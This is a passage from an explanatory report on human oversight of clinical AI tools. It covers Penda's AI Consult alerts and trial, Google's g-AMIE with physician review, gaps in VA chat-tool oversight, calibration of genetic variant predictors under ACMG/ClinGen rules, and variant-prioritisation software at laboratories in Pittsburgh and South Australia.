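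These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. By their ratings, roughly half the patients still received faulty treatment after both a person and a language model had checked it. The ratings are uncertain, however, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

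The physicians also judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and notes in the AI group were longer. Some of the improvement, particularly the 32 per cent reduction in history-taking errors, could therefore reflect better documentation of the same care. Better documentation is less likely to explain the fall in wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medications.

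Patients in the AI group did not report clearly better health. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients by phone. Clinicians with AI Consult spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

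OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Its involvement is a reason to want independent evidence, which a later trial provides.

### Visits left in red

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians responded to alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any field returned red. When a clinician changes her entry after an alert, the software checks it again, and the colour normally turns yellow or green if she has dealt with the problem.

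AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At the start, both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, even though the AI group was supposed to acknowledge every red alert and the other group saw none. Slow responses and unreliable pop-ups were partly to blame, but the result is still a reason not to treat a compulsory click as evidence of review. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20 per cent in the AI group and was still 40 per cent in the other.

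This number is useful for system-level oversight because it covers every visit and shows which clinics or clinicians rarely act on serious alerts. It is also somewhat related to quality. The physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits where the treatment check ended in red, 54 per cent where it ended in yellow and 34 per cent where it ended in green.

The last of these figures implies that a clinician could clear every red alert and still make a treatment error in a third of her visits. Reviewing only the visits left in red would miss these errors.

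A visit can also be left in red because the clinician was right to override the alert. One clinician complained that AI Consult gave red alerts for injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Her rate gets worse if she ignores the alert. It improves if she prescribes tablets, which is worse for the patient, or if she rewords the note to clear the alert without changing the treatment.

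A plan that uses this measure should include a prompt for the clinician to give a short reason when she leaves an alert in red, which would record the ignored alert as an override. A senior clinician could then review a sample of those reasons and a sample of visits that ended in green.

### Coaching and faster software

After the first month, Penda tried several ways to get clinicians to respond to alerts more often. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions used real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers also told clinicians their individual left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their peers, and many clinicians were surprised.

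Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the alert came too late to change anything. Penda coached them to write during the visit and wait for AI Consult's response before the next step. Managers had also watched clinicians at work and found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once, a problem the engineers fixed.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 per cent in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but the software had also become faster and more reliable, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Coaching also didn't work for everyone, as the tenth of clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first but slipped back towards the end.

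Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent in the other group. This is more encouraging than the Polish colonoscopy results, but Penda measured it while the clinicians still had the tool, so the result doesn't show how well they would work without it.

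Sharing individual rates rewards clinicians for agreeing with the software. This does little harm while the advice is good. But if an update made the advice worse, clinicians would still be under pressure to follow it, and the left-in-red rate would still look excellent.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger test of patient outcomes. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed data from 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025.

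The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

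WEMU reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic provided 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so it can't settle whether patients benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

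Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often in the AI group. They also examined 1,000 red alerts, which provides rare evidence on whether operators handle alerts correctly.

| Question about the 1,000 red alerts | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly in 918, neutral in 40, somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 |
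| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully in 195, partly in 573, not at all in 232 |
| Was her decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes in 284, no in 716 |

The experiments with planted errors show the risk of clinicians following bad advice, but the more common problem at Penda was clinicians not properly following good advice. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part, even if every outright refusal was unjustified. Partly following the advice might be enough to turn a red alert yellow, and the left-in-red rate would then count the decision as a success.

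The clinician's power to refuse matters most for the 42 alerts that gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. The chance of any one alert giving such advice is low, at about 4 per cent, but a busy clinic would see it regularly. A department that reviews its own alerts should start with those that gave such advice and check whether anyone acted on them.

The trial also had system-level oversight that ordinary clinics lack. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or stopping the trial. Researchers had to report every death or hospital admission to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. Reviewers linked none of the 6 deaths and 27 admissions to AI Consult, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so continued monitoring after the trial depends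 mostly on Penda.

### Physician approval after an AI interview

In Penda's clinics, a clinician examines the patient and software comments on the clinician's work. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, where Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient by text message and a physician later reviews its assessment.

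g-AMIE may ask the patient questions but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each message for such advice before it goes out. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps.

The physician reviews the case in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the full interview, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until she decides, which is a stronger safeguard than an alert she can dismiss.

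The test used actors and 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician with little experience, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them was allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had done the interview, and other physicians rated the outcome.

g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the junior physicians. Software scored the diagnoses, though human raters also preferred g-AMIE's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working and normally give advice as they talk.

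Physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this is a rough estimate. The reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases, but independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half the cases. The raters' usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. The reviewers did consistently correct made-up details in g-AMIE's output, so the review had some value as a check on facts.

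Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what the note was for. Even so, a hospital that adopted this arrangement could not rely on approval rates to show that its physicians were catching errors. It would need to give them test cases with a wrong diagnosis in the draft and count how many they caught.

The reviewer also depends on the questions that g-AMIE asked. It covered 64 per cent of the warning symptoms listed for each case, more than either group of clinicians did, but the reviewer could not ask the patient about the rest. Unlike Njeri at Penda, she also could not examine the patient. Some reviewers wanted a way to contact the patient directly.

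### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Both systems record the AI's output and what the clinician did with it. Penda's managers could view the entries, alerts and final notes for over 8,000 checks a day. Clinicians could reject a response with a thumbs-down button, which they did 1,069 times.

These records matter most after something goes wrong. During the first month of the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of his breathing. The investigators knew that the alerts had been issued, but Penda had not yet started recording acknowledgements, so they could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

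The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs American hospitals for veterans, lets staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. Clinicians can copy the answers into the medical record and use them to support medical decisions. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the VHA had no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI. Without one, according to the memorandum, the VHA has no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns.

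The finding came from interviews with officials and does not include a case of patient harm. The VA Office of Inspector General's full review, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), which followed in June, shows that staff could report errors through a general patient safety system, although the office's online summary describes the gap as the lack of a formal process to "report" and track risks. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year but had no category for AI, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it.

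The tools had probably caused some errors or near misses. A study of AI-written clinical notes, cited in the June review, found a fabrication rate of 1.5 per cent, and 44 per cent of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The inspectors' search won't find an invented symptom that a doctor deleted without reporting. If the doctor overlooked it, an investigator can't later tell whether the note came from a chat tool, because the VHA doesn't label such notes.

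The VHA had already classed a similar tool, which listens to visits and drafts notes, as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use, continued monitoring and additional human oversight. These rules did not apply to the chat tools because officials compared them to search engines, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for writing notes. An oversight plan should classify a tool by what staff do with it.

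The VHA accepted the recommendations, one of them only in principle, and aims to complete them by April 2027. It plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it. The category will help only when the person filing the report knows that AI was involved, so the notes also need a label.

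## How a computer prediction becomes evidence about a genetic variant

A genomic analyst can rarely tell from a change in DNA alone whether it has made a child ill, so she cannot check a prediction as directly as a clinical officer can check a doubtful alert by examining the patient again. She has to combine several kinds of evidence, and a computer prediction is only one of them. To oversee a variant interpretation tool, she needs to know how much its predictions should count.

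### Variants and their five classes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for a protein. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Everyone has many variants, and nearly all are harmless. Missense variants, which replace one amino acid (a building block of the protein) with another, are especially hard to judge. Farris (2026), in *Clinical Variant Interpretation*, gives the example Arg515Ser, in which serine replaces arginine at position 515. After such a change, the protein may work normally, badly or not at all.

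Laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance (VUS), likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). In 2015 two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), published the framework that most laboratories use. It covers evidence such as how rare the variant is, whether affected relatives also have it, how the altered protein behaves in experiments, and how well the patient's illness fits the gene. Each kind of evidence has a code, such as PP3 for a computer prediction that the variant is harmful and BP4 for a prediction that it is harmless.

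Evidence can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. The original rules listed combinations of evidence that classify a variant. For example, *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* says that two moderate and two supporting pieces make a variant likely pathogenic. Tavtigian and colleagues later assigned the four strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, with negative points for evidence that a variant is benign. The combination above scores 6 points. The cut-offs below are those given in *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility, and the probabilities are calculated with the formula in the next part.

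| Class | Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | over 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% |
| VUS | 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% |
| Likely benign | −1 to −6 | 5% to 0.1% |
| Benign | −7 or lower | under 0.1% |

### One variant, five points or six

The formula starts from a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. The usual prior is 0.10. The odds say how many times more likely the evidence is if the variant is pathogenic than if it is benign. Eight points correspond to odds of 350, a constant that *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* also uses, so

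$$\text{odds} = 350^{\,\text{points}/8}$$

$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\text{odds} \times \text{prior}}{(\text{odds} - 1) \times \text{prior} + 1}$$

Suppose a child with unexplained seizures has a missense variant in an epilepsy gene. REVEL, a predictor that combines the scores of several others, gives it 0.95, which counts as strong evidence (4 points). The variant is absent from databases of the general population, which adds 1 point. Five points give odds of about 38.9, and

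$$\frac{38.9 \times 0.10}{37.9 \times 0.10 + 1} \approx 0.81$$

The variant is probably the cause, but it is still classified as a VUS. The analyst then reads that the child's symptoms are typical of the disease linked to this gene and adds another supporting point, bringing the total to 6. This raises the odds to about 80.9 and the probability to 0.90, so the variant is reclassified as likely pathogenic.

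That single point can change the child's care. Doctors usually act on a likely pathogenic variant but not on a VUS. With a diagnosis, they can stop searching for other causes and, in some genetic epilepsies, avoid common seizure drugs that make the condition worse. *AI in variant analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a misclassified variant can also hide the need to test relatives, or to test embryos before a later pregnancy.

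A computer prediction can supply the point that decides how a variant is classified. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* lists a variant, Ala237Glu, in a gene linked to childhood glaucoma. The variant has 4 points because patients also carried a harmful variant in their other copy of the gene, 1 point for rarity and 1 for a computer prediction. Without the prediction, it would be classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

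### How ClinGen calibrated the predictors

Under the 2015 framework, a prediction counted as supporting evidence if several programs agreed. But many programs use the same data and methods, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Laboratories also tended to use the developers' own cut-offs, which *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) found could be misleading. The recommended cut-off for pathogenic variants in CADD, a widely used predictor, was 20, but a score of 20 was about six times as likely for a benign variant as for a pathogenic one.

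Their calibration was for ClinGen, a consortium that refines the ACMG/AMP rules. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers took 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified in ClinVar, a public database. They left out variants that the developers had used to train the predictors, where they could identify them.
2. Around each score they examined a narrow band with at least 100 classified variants, and compared how often pathogenic and benign variants fell into it.
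3. They adjusted the counts because ClinVar has an unusually high share of pathogenic variants. Among rare missense variants in disease genes, they estimated the true share at 4.4 per cent.
4. They set each cut-off so that every score beyond it provided the required strength of evidence, with a margin for statistical error.
5. They checked the cut-offs on 9,114 variants that had entered ClinVar later.

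The narrow bands matter because extreme scores would raise an average taken over all high scores, which would then overstate the evidence from a borderline score. Even with narrow bands, a variant at the strong cut-off could have a 39 per cent chance of being benign if nothing else were known about it.

*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three newer predictors: AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY. All three could provide strong evidence of harm, though sometimes for very few variants, and they were at best modestly better than the older tools. The researchers declined to recommend a fourth, EVE, because it had scores for only some of the genes.

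| Points | REVEL | AlphaMissense | VARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strong) | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more | 0.965 or more |
| 3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 | 0.915 to 0.964 |
| 2 (moderate) | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 | 0.842 to 0.914 |
| 1 (supporting) | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 | 0.675 to 0.841 |
| 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 | 0.252 to 0.674 |
| −1 | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 | 0.117 to 0.251 |
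| −2 | 0.053 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 | 0.064 to 0.116 |
| −3 or lower | 0.052 or less | 0.070 or less | 0.063 or less |

The 2015 rules have no 3-point level, so a 3-point score counts as moderate for now. AlphaMissense's developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" at scores of 0.564 and above, but a score of 0.564 earns no points in the calibration. Bergquist and colleagues object to this use of a clinical term. An analyst who sees the label could easily mistake it for the variant's clinical classification.

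Some researchers find the calibrated cut-offs too cautious. *In Silico Assessment of SYNGAP1 Missense Variant Pathogenicity* criticises them for leaving many variants without a usable prediction, and in the 2022 calibration most tools gave no evidence for 26 to 50 per cent of variants. This is inconvenient, but a middling score gives the analyst very little information. Cut-offs for individual genes may recover some of what is lost, and *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* tests this approach.

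### What a reviewer has to check

The child's variant was one point short of a diagnosis, so a small mistake in the evidence could have led to a false diagnosis. Suppose the analyst adds 2 points because the variant lies in a part of the protein where harmful variants cluster. With the strong prediction and the point for rarity, the total is 7, which classifies the variant as likely pathogenic. But she may have counted one fact twice, because the predictor's high score may partly reflect the importance of that region. Pejaver and colleagues recommend a limit of 4 points for these two kinds of evidence together, which brings the total back to 5. Rarity can count in full, provided that the predictor doesn't use population frequency.

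Circular evidence is also possible in the glaucoma table, where two variants at position 117 of the protein each get credit because another harmful variant occurs at the same position. If each variant is evidence for the other, at least one has to qualify as harmful without that credit, and one does, with 8 points.

ClinVar can create a similar circularity. An entry that already lists the child's variant as pathogenic may not independently confirm the prediction, because the developers may have trained the predictor on that entry, or the laboratory that submitted it may have relied on the same predictor. The analyst should read the evidence behind the entry and check its date. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* deals with the circularity by removing predictions from the expert classifications before comparing them with new ones.

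The framework once had a code, PP5, that gave credit simply because a reputable source had called a variant pathogenic. ClinGen has withdrawn it, but software may still apply it. Illumina's *New in Emedgene v100.39.0* (2025) describes an option to exclude PP5 from automatic classification, so a laboratory using this software should check that the option is selected.

The cut-offs in the table hold only for missense variants. For small insertions and deletions that leave the rest of the protein's sequence readable, *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* found no tool that met the standard for missense predictors. Its cut-offs apply only to the tool versions it tested. Cut-offs can also differ by gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* proposes counting AlphaMissense scores of 0.65 or less as evidence that a variant in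 *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer, is harmless, although a score of 0.60 does not count as evidence either way in the general table.

An analyst who tries several predictors and keeps the most extreme score will overstate the evidence. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend that the laboratory choose one tool before anyone sees the results. The case record should name the tool and its version and give the raw score, because a reviewer can't check the choice of tool or the score without them.

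The analyst also needs to confirm that the software has described the variant correctly. Cells can assemble a gene's instructions into several versions, called transcripts, and the same DNA change may alter the protein in one transcript and have no effect in another. The analyst also needs to check that the software has considered the right disease. In a trial of draft rules described below, laboratories classified a variant that destroys a gene's protein, although the gene causes disease in some other way. All 30 classifications put the variant in the lowest group of VUS. Software that considered only the damage to the protein would have ranked it far too high.

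The last supporting point for the child came from her symptoms, which someone had to enter. The National Academies' *Exploring Applications of AI in Genomics and Precision Health* (2026) gives an example from Melissa Haendel of the University of North Carolina. A clinician recorded "mesocardia", meaning that the heart lies in the middle of the chest, and a common conversion method turned it into "congenital heart disease", a broader term that matches far more genes. Reviewers who read only the converted terms will not notice the lost detail, so they should compare the terms with the clinician's notes.

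### How often laboratories and software disagree

Qualified laboratories often assign different classes to the same variant. *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* (Mitev, 2026) summarises the published comparisons. Nine laboratories agreed on the exact class for 66 per cent of variants in one study, and the same consortium reached 72 to 76 per cent in another. A later analysis of nine genomic projects found 54 per cent agreement, but only 11 per cent of variants had differences that mattered clinically. A disagreement between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic", for example, seldom changes care.

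This makes it hard to give automated classifiers a simple error rate. When software and a laboratory disagree, the laboratory may have had family information that was not in the file or used older rules, or one of them may be wrong. Mitev sorts disagreements into six categories, only one of which is a defect in the classifier. He works for Helena Bioinformatics, which develops such a classifier, and a developer that sorts these disagreements itself could explain away its own errors. His safeguards help somewhat. For instance, a case becomes a priority for repair if an expert panel's evidence supports the laboratory. It would still be better for the laboratory's own staff to assign the categories.

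Even the method of adding up the evidence can change a variant's class. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points system to 6,606 variants that expert panels had classified, and 299 (4.5 per cent) changed class. Of these, 71 dropped from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to VUS, and five rose from VUS to likely pathogenic. Before switching to points-based software, a laboratory should therefore rerun a set of old cases and have someone examine every variant that moves between VUS and likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

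The framework's new version, 4.0, may reduce the disagreement. ACMG (2025) announced that version 4.0 would keep the five classes and add a points system. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants. For 28 of them, over 90 per cent of classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, uncertain or on the benign side. Agreement in daily work will probably be lower, since each laboratory has to find its own evidence.

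Three of the four variants that participants objected to most had become likely benign on a single negative point. By the formula above, such a variant still has a 5 per cent chance of being pathogenic. One weak prediction that a variant is harmless can supply that point. Laboratories seldom report likely benign variants, so a mistake would be easy to overlook.

Version 4.0 is not ready for patient reports. ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* carries a warning against clinical use. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a data format for the new version, was still a draft in August 2026. Laboratories should keep using the 2015 framework and ClinGen's refinements until the final text appears.

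### Whether to report a VUS

*Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the ACMG, bases the decision whether to report a VUS mainly on why the patient had the test. It advises laboratories to report a VUS when the patient has symptoms and the gene fits them, and generally to leave it out for people without symptoms, such as those in a population screening programme. There are exceptions, for example when a couple has carrier screening and one partner has a VUS in a gene where the other has a pathogenic variant.

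The formula helps explain the distinction. The same odds that gave the child's variant a probability of 81 per cent give only 64 per cent if the prior is 4.4 per cent, as it is among rare missense variants in the population. A person without symptoms also has no illness for the variant to explain.

The statement encourages laboratories to divide VUS into low, mid and high groups and to name the group on the report. The child's variant, with 5 points, would be in the high group under the draft rules. Laboratories can move the low group to a separate section, or omit it from the reports of tests that rarely find a cause. They should also say what evidence could settle a variant's classification. For this child, that evidence would probably come from testing both parents, because a variant that neither parent has is more likely to explain a severe childhood illness.

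Too many uncertain results can do harm. About a third of reports from multigene panels contain a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), and the rate is higher in people whose ancestry is poorly represented in research. Doctors may treat a VUS as the cause of an illness when it isn't, or dismiss one that is. However, patients' representatives in the ACMG's survey of 828 people generally wanted more of these results than clinicians and laboratory staff did. There were only 36 representatives, mostly from advocacy groups, so they may not speak for most patients. Compliance with the statement is voluntary.

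### When a classification changes

A laboratory may reclassify a variant because of a new family study, an experiment, better population data or a new calibration. *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the calibrated cut-offs to missense VUS that had already appeared in patients' reports. According to Mighton and colleagues, 75 to 95 per cent of reclassified VUS move towards benign. A doctor who treats every VUS as a probable diagnosis will therefore usually be wrong, although variants in the high group are more likely to move towards pathogenic.

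The ACMG encourages laboratories to issue an updated report when the class changes, and suggests an order of priority for those that cannot update them all:

1. A pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign variant becomes a VUS or moves to the opposite side.
2. A VUS moves to either side.
3. A variant moves between "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic", or between "benign" and "likely benign".

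Changes between low and high variants of uncertain significance (VUS) should probably come before the third group. A lost diagnosis is in the first group because nobody expects it and a family may already have acted on the old report.

The updated report should go to the clinician who ordered the test, who can tell the patient and any relatives tested because of the first result. That clinician may have moved or retired, so an oversight plan should name a department as a second recipient and require confirmation that someone has read the report. The laboratory should also update its ClinVar entry. In January 2026, 78 per cent of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar had been submitted by only one laboratory each, so other laboratories often have no second entry for comparison.

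If a variant's class changed because of a software fault rather than new evidence, the laboratory also needs to tell its director at once, because the same fault may have affected other patients. It needs to give the software provider the version and an example of the error. Someone then has to search earlier cases for the same error, which is possible only if the laboratory has recorded which evidence points came from the software.

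## Two genomics laboratories that let software choose what people review

A person's genome differs from the reference sequence at millions of places, so laboratories use software to select the few variants that people review. Analysts can't weigh the evidence for a variant they never see. An exome laboratory in Pittsburgh and a newborn screening study in South Australia have published how they select variants and what their software missed. The Pittsburgh staff also search outside the software's list, while the South Australian study uses a script to determine whether a baby's variants need human review.

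### From symptoms to sign-out in Pittsburgh

The clinical genomics laboratory at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, began using Illumina's Emedgene software in 2021. Its ranking of variants depends on the symptom terms the genetic counsellor enters, and Pan and colleagues warn that a long list of vague terms can distort the ranking. A third of the children with "Absent speech" received a diagnosis, compared with 15 per cent of those with "Fatigue", though this may only be because absent speech more often has a genetic cause.

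The analyst reviews everything in Emedgene's "most likely" and "candidate" groups, then checks the "preset bins", which are filters the laboratory defined itself. One bin contains variants already known to cause disease, and another contains large deletions and duplications that fit the child's symptoms. A variant can appear in these bins even if Emedgene's ranking left it out.

Besides the reviews by the counsellor and the laboratory director, the laboratory confirms most disease-causing variants with a second method, usually Sanger sequencing, which reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. It skips this step for some variants whose first result was of high enough quality.

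In one case, laboratory staff needed a test of the patient's father to tell apart two variants that the software had rightly flagged. The patient was a 16-year-old boy with seizures and attacks of paralysis on one side. Emedgene tagged his variants in *MAPK8IP3* and *ATP1A3* as "most likely". Both genes fitted his symptoms, and his mother carried neither variant. His father's sample, which arrived later, contained the *MAPK8IP3* variant, so the laboratory downgraded it to likely benign. The *ATP1A3* variant was new in the boy, so the laboratory upgraded it to likely pathogenic.

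### What Emedgene flagged

The table counts small variants only.

| Emedgene's label | Disease-causing variants in diagnosed children | Variants reported in uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Most likely" | 114 (75.0%) | 178 (37.3%) |
| "Candidate" | 36 (23.7%) | 269 (56.4%) |
| Not flagged | 2 (1.3%) | 30 (6.3%) |
| Total | 152 | 477 |

Pan and colleagues describe the 114 variants as ranked in the top ten, but an older version of Emedgene labelled some of them without giving a rank. Of the 95 disease-causing variants with a rank, 75 were in the top ten, including 32 ranked first. The 20 outside the top ten had a median rank of 19, and the lowest was ranked 66th. An analyst who stopped reading at rank 20 would have missed about half of them.

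The two unflagged variants were in *CYP21A2* and *ABCC6*. The quality filter had removed them, and staff found them by hand. A variant inherited from only one parent should appear in about half of the DNA fragments read at that position. Near-identical copies of these genes reduced the share to 11 and 15 per cent, below the filter's 20 per cent cutoff. A more specific laboratory test later confirmed both variants. Pan and colleagues suggest an extra preset bin for such genes, with a lower cutoff or none.

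The laboratory found the 30 unflagged variants in uncertain cases only through the preset bins. Pan and colleagues attribute most of these omissions to limited evidence and to diseases that vary from person to person or don't affect every carrier. It is hard to say how much the omissions matter, because most variants of uncertain significance turn out to be harmless. But a laboratory that relied on Emedgene alone could not have reported any harmful ones among them.

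This count excludes large deletions and duplications, which contributed to nearly a fifth of the diagnoses. Another company's software detected them and did not pass its quality data to Emedgene. In a smaller outside test, *Evaluating seven bioinformatics platforms for tertiary analysis of genomic data*, Emedgene ranked 22 of 24 variants in the top ten. Of the other two, it failed to prioritise one that cuts a protein short and did not detect the other, a large deletion or duplication.

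### Why reported variants cannot reveal every miss

The flagging rate of 150 out of 152 (98.7 per cent) does not count disease-causing variants that both Emedgene and the staff missed, so it would be the same no matter how many there were.

This hidden group can be large. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* (Sonner, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports on 440 patients in Northern Ireland with undiagnosed rare diseases. The first analysis used only genes on panels matched to the patients' symptoms and led to 62 diagnoses. Staff then re-examined the other patients with Exomiser, a program that ranks variants by how harmful they look and how well they fit the symptoms, and made 27 more diagnoses. The first analysis had therefore found 70 per cent of the 89 diagnoses, but the misses would not have appeared in its own reports.

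In 23 of the 27 cases, the panel did not rate the gene as well established at the time. Usually the evidence linking the gene to the disease was still too weak, so these cases cannot all fairly be called errors. A filter on inheritance patterns removed two variants. In the last two cases, the variant was available, but the clinician did not select it.

Two different methods also make it possible to estimate what both missed. Sonner and colleagues calculated that Exomiser would have placed 53 of the first 62 diagnoses in its top five. Exomiser therefore missed 9 diagnoses for every 53 it found. If it did equally well on patients whom the panels had missed, the 27 it found there imply

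$$27 \times \frac{9}{53} \approx 5$$

further diagnoses that neither method found. The true number is probably higher, because both methods used the same sequence data and the same descriptions of symptoms, and an error in either could mislead both.

The published Pittsburgh figures don't allow this calculation, because they show only what the preset bins added to Emedgene's list. If the laboratory recorded whether the bins alone would have caught each reported variant, it could estimate how many variants both routes missed.

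Pan and colleagues hope that reviewing variants outside the AI groups will eventually show where manual reading can stop. That is a reasonable aim, but the laboratory would first need an estimate of this kind. The study also had no comparison period without AI and did not measure staff time, so it can't establish how many diagnoses the software added or how many hours it saved.

*Balancing automation and expertise* compared Emedgene with an expert-guided search in genes that can cause lupus. Emedgene started with 2,906 candidate variants and the expert-guided search with 8,391, and both found the same two patients with a single-gene disease. However, Emedgene left 78 variants for staff to research in the literature, while the expert-guided search left 56, so Emedgene's shorter starting list did not reduce literature research, the slowest part of the work. Two patients are far too few to show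 that the methods find the same diseases.

### Newborn screening in South Australia

Chowdhury, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-automated genomic newborn screening highlights complexities in reporting*, describe NewbornsInSA, a research study that sequences babies' genomes from dried blood spots. It looks for treatable, mostly early-onset conditions in 613 genes and gives each family a "high chance" or "low chance" result. In Pittsburgh, staff found the two variants that Emedgene had missed because the child's illness pointed them to the gene. Analysts in NewbornsInSA usually can't search this way because most of the babies have no symptoms.

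NewbornsInSA also uses Emedgene. Its script then checks the 613 genes for variants that meet at least one of several criteria, such as being listed in ClinVar as disease-causing or being likely to disable the gene. If the script finds none, it labels the baby "low chance". Otherwise it labels the baby "for review", and an analyst examines the variants.

The laboratory tested the script and the analyst separately on 46 stored blood spots from patients with known results. The analyst did not know those results.

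| | 31 known positives | 15 known negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 31 "for review" | 6 "for review", 9 "low chance" |
| Analyst | 30 "high chance", 1 "low chance" | 15 "low chance" |

The analyst's one error concerned a child with ethylmalonic encephalopathy, a severe metabolic disease. The script had flagged the child's variant in the gene *ETHE1*, but the analyst classified it as uncertain, and the study team does not report uncertain variants. Biochemical tests had raised the variant to likely pathogenic during the original diagnosis, but the analyst did not have those results. A second reader with the same file could easily have made the same mistake. The team is now exploring whether to add biochemical tests.

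### Filters that fail together

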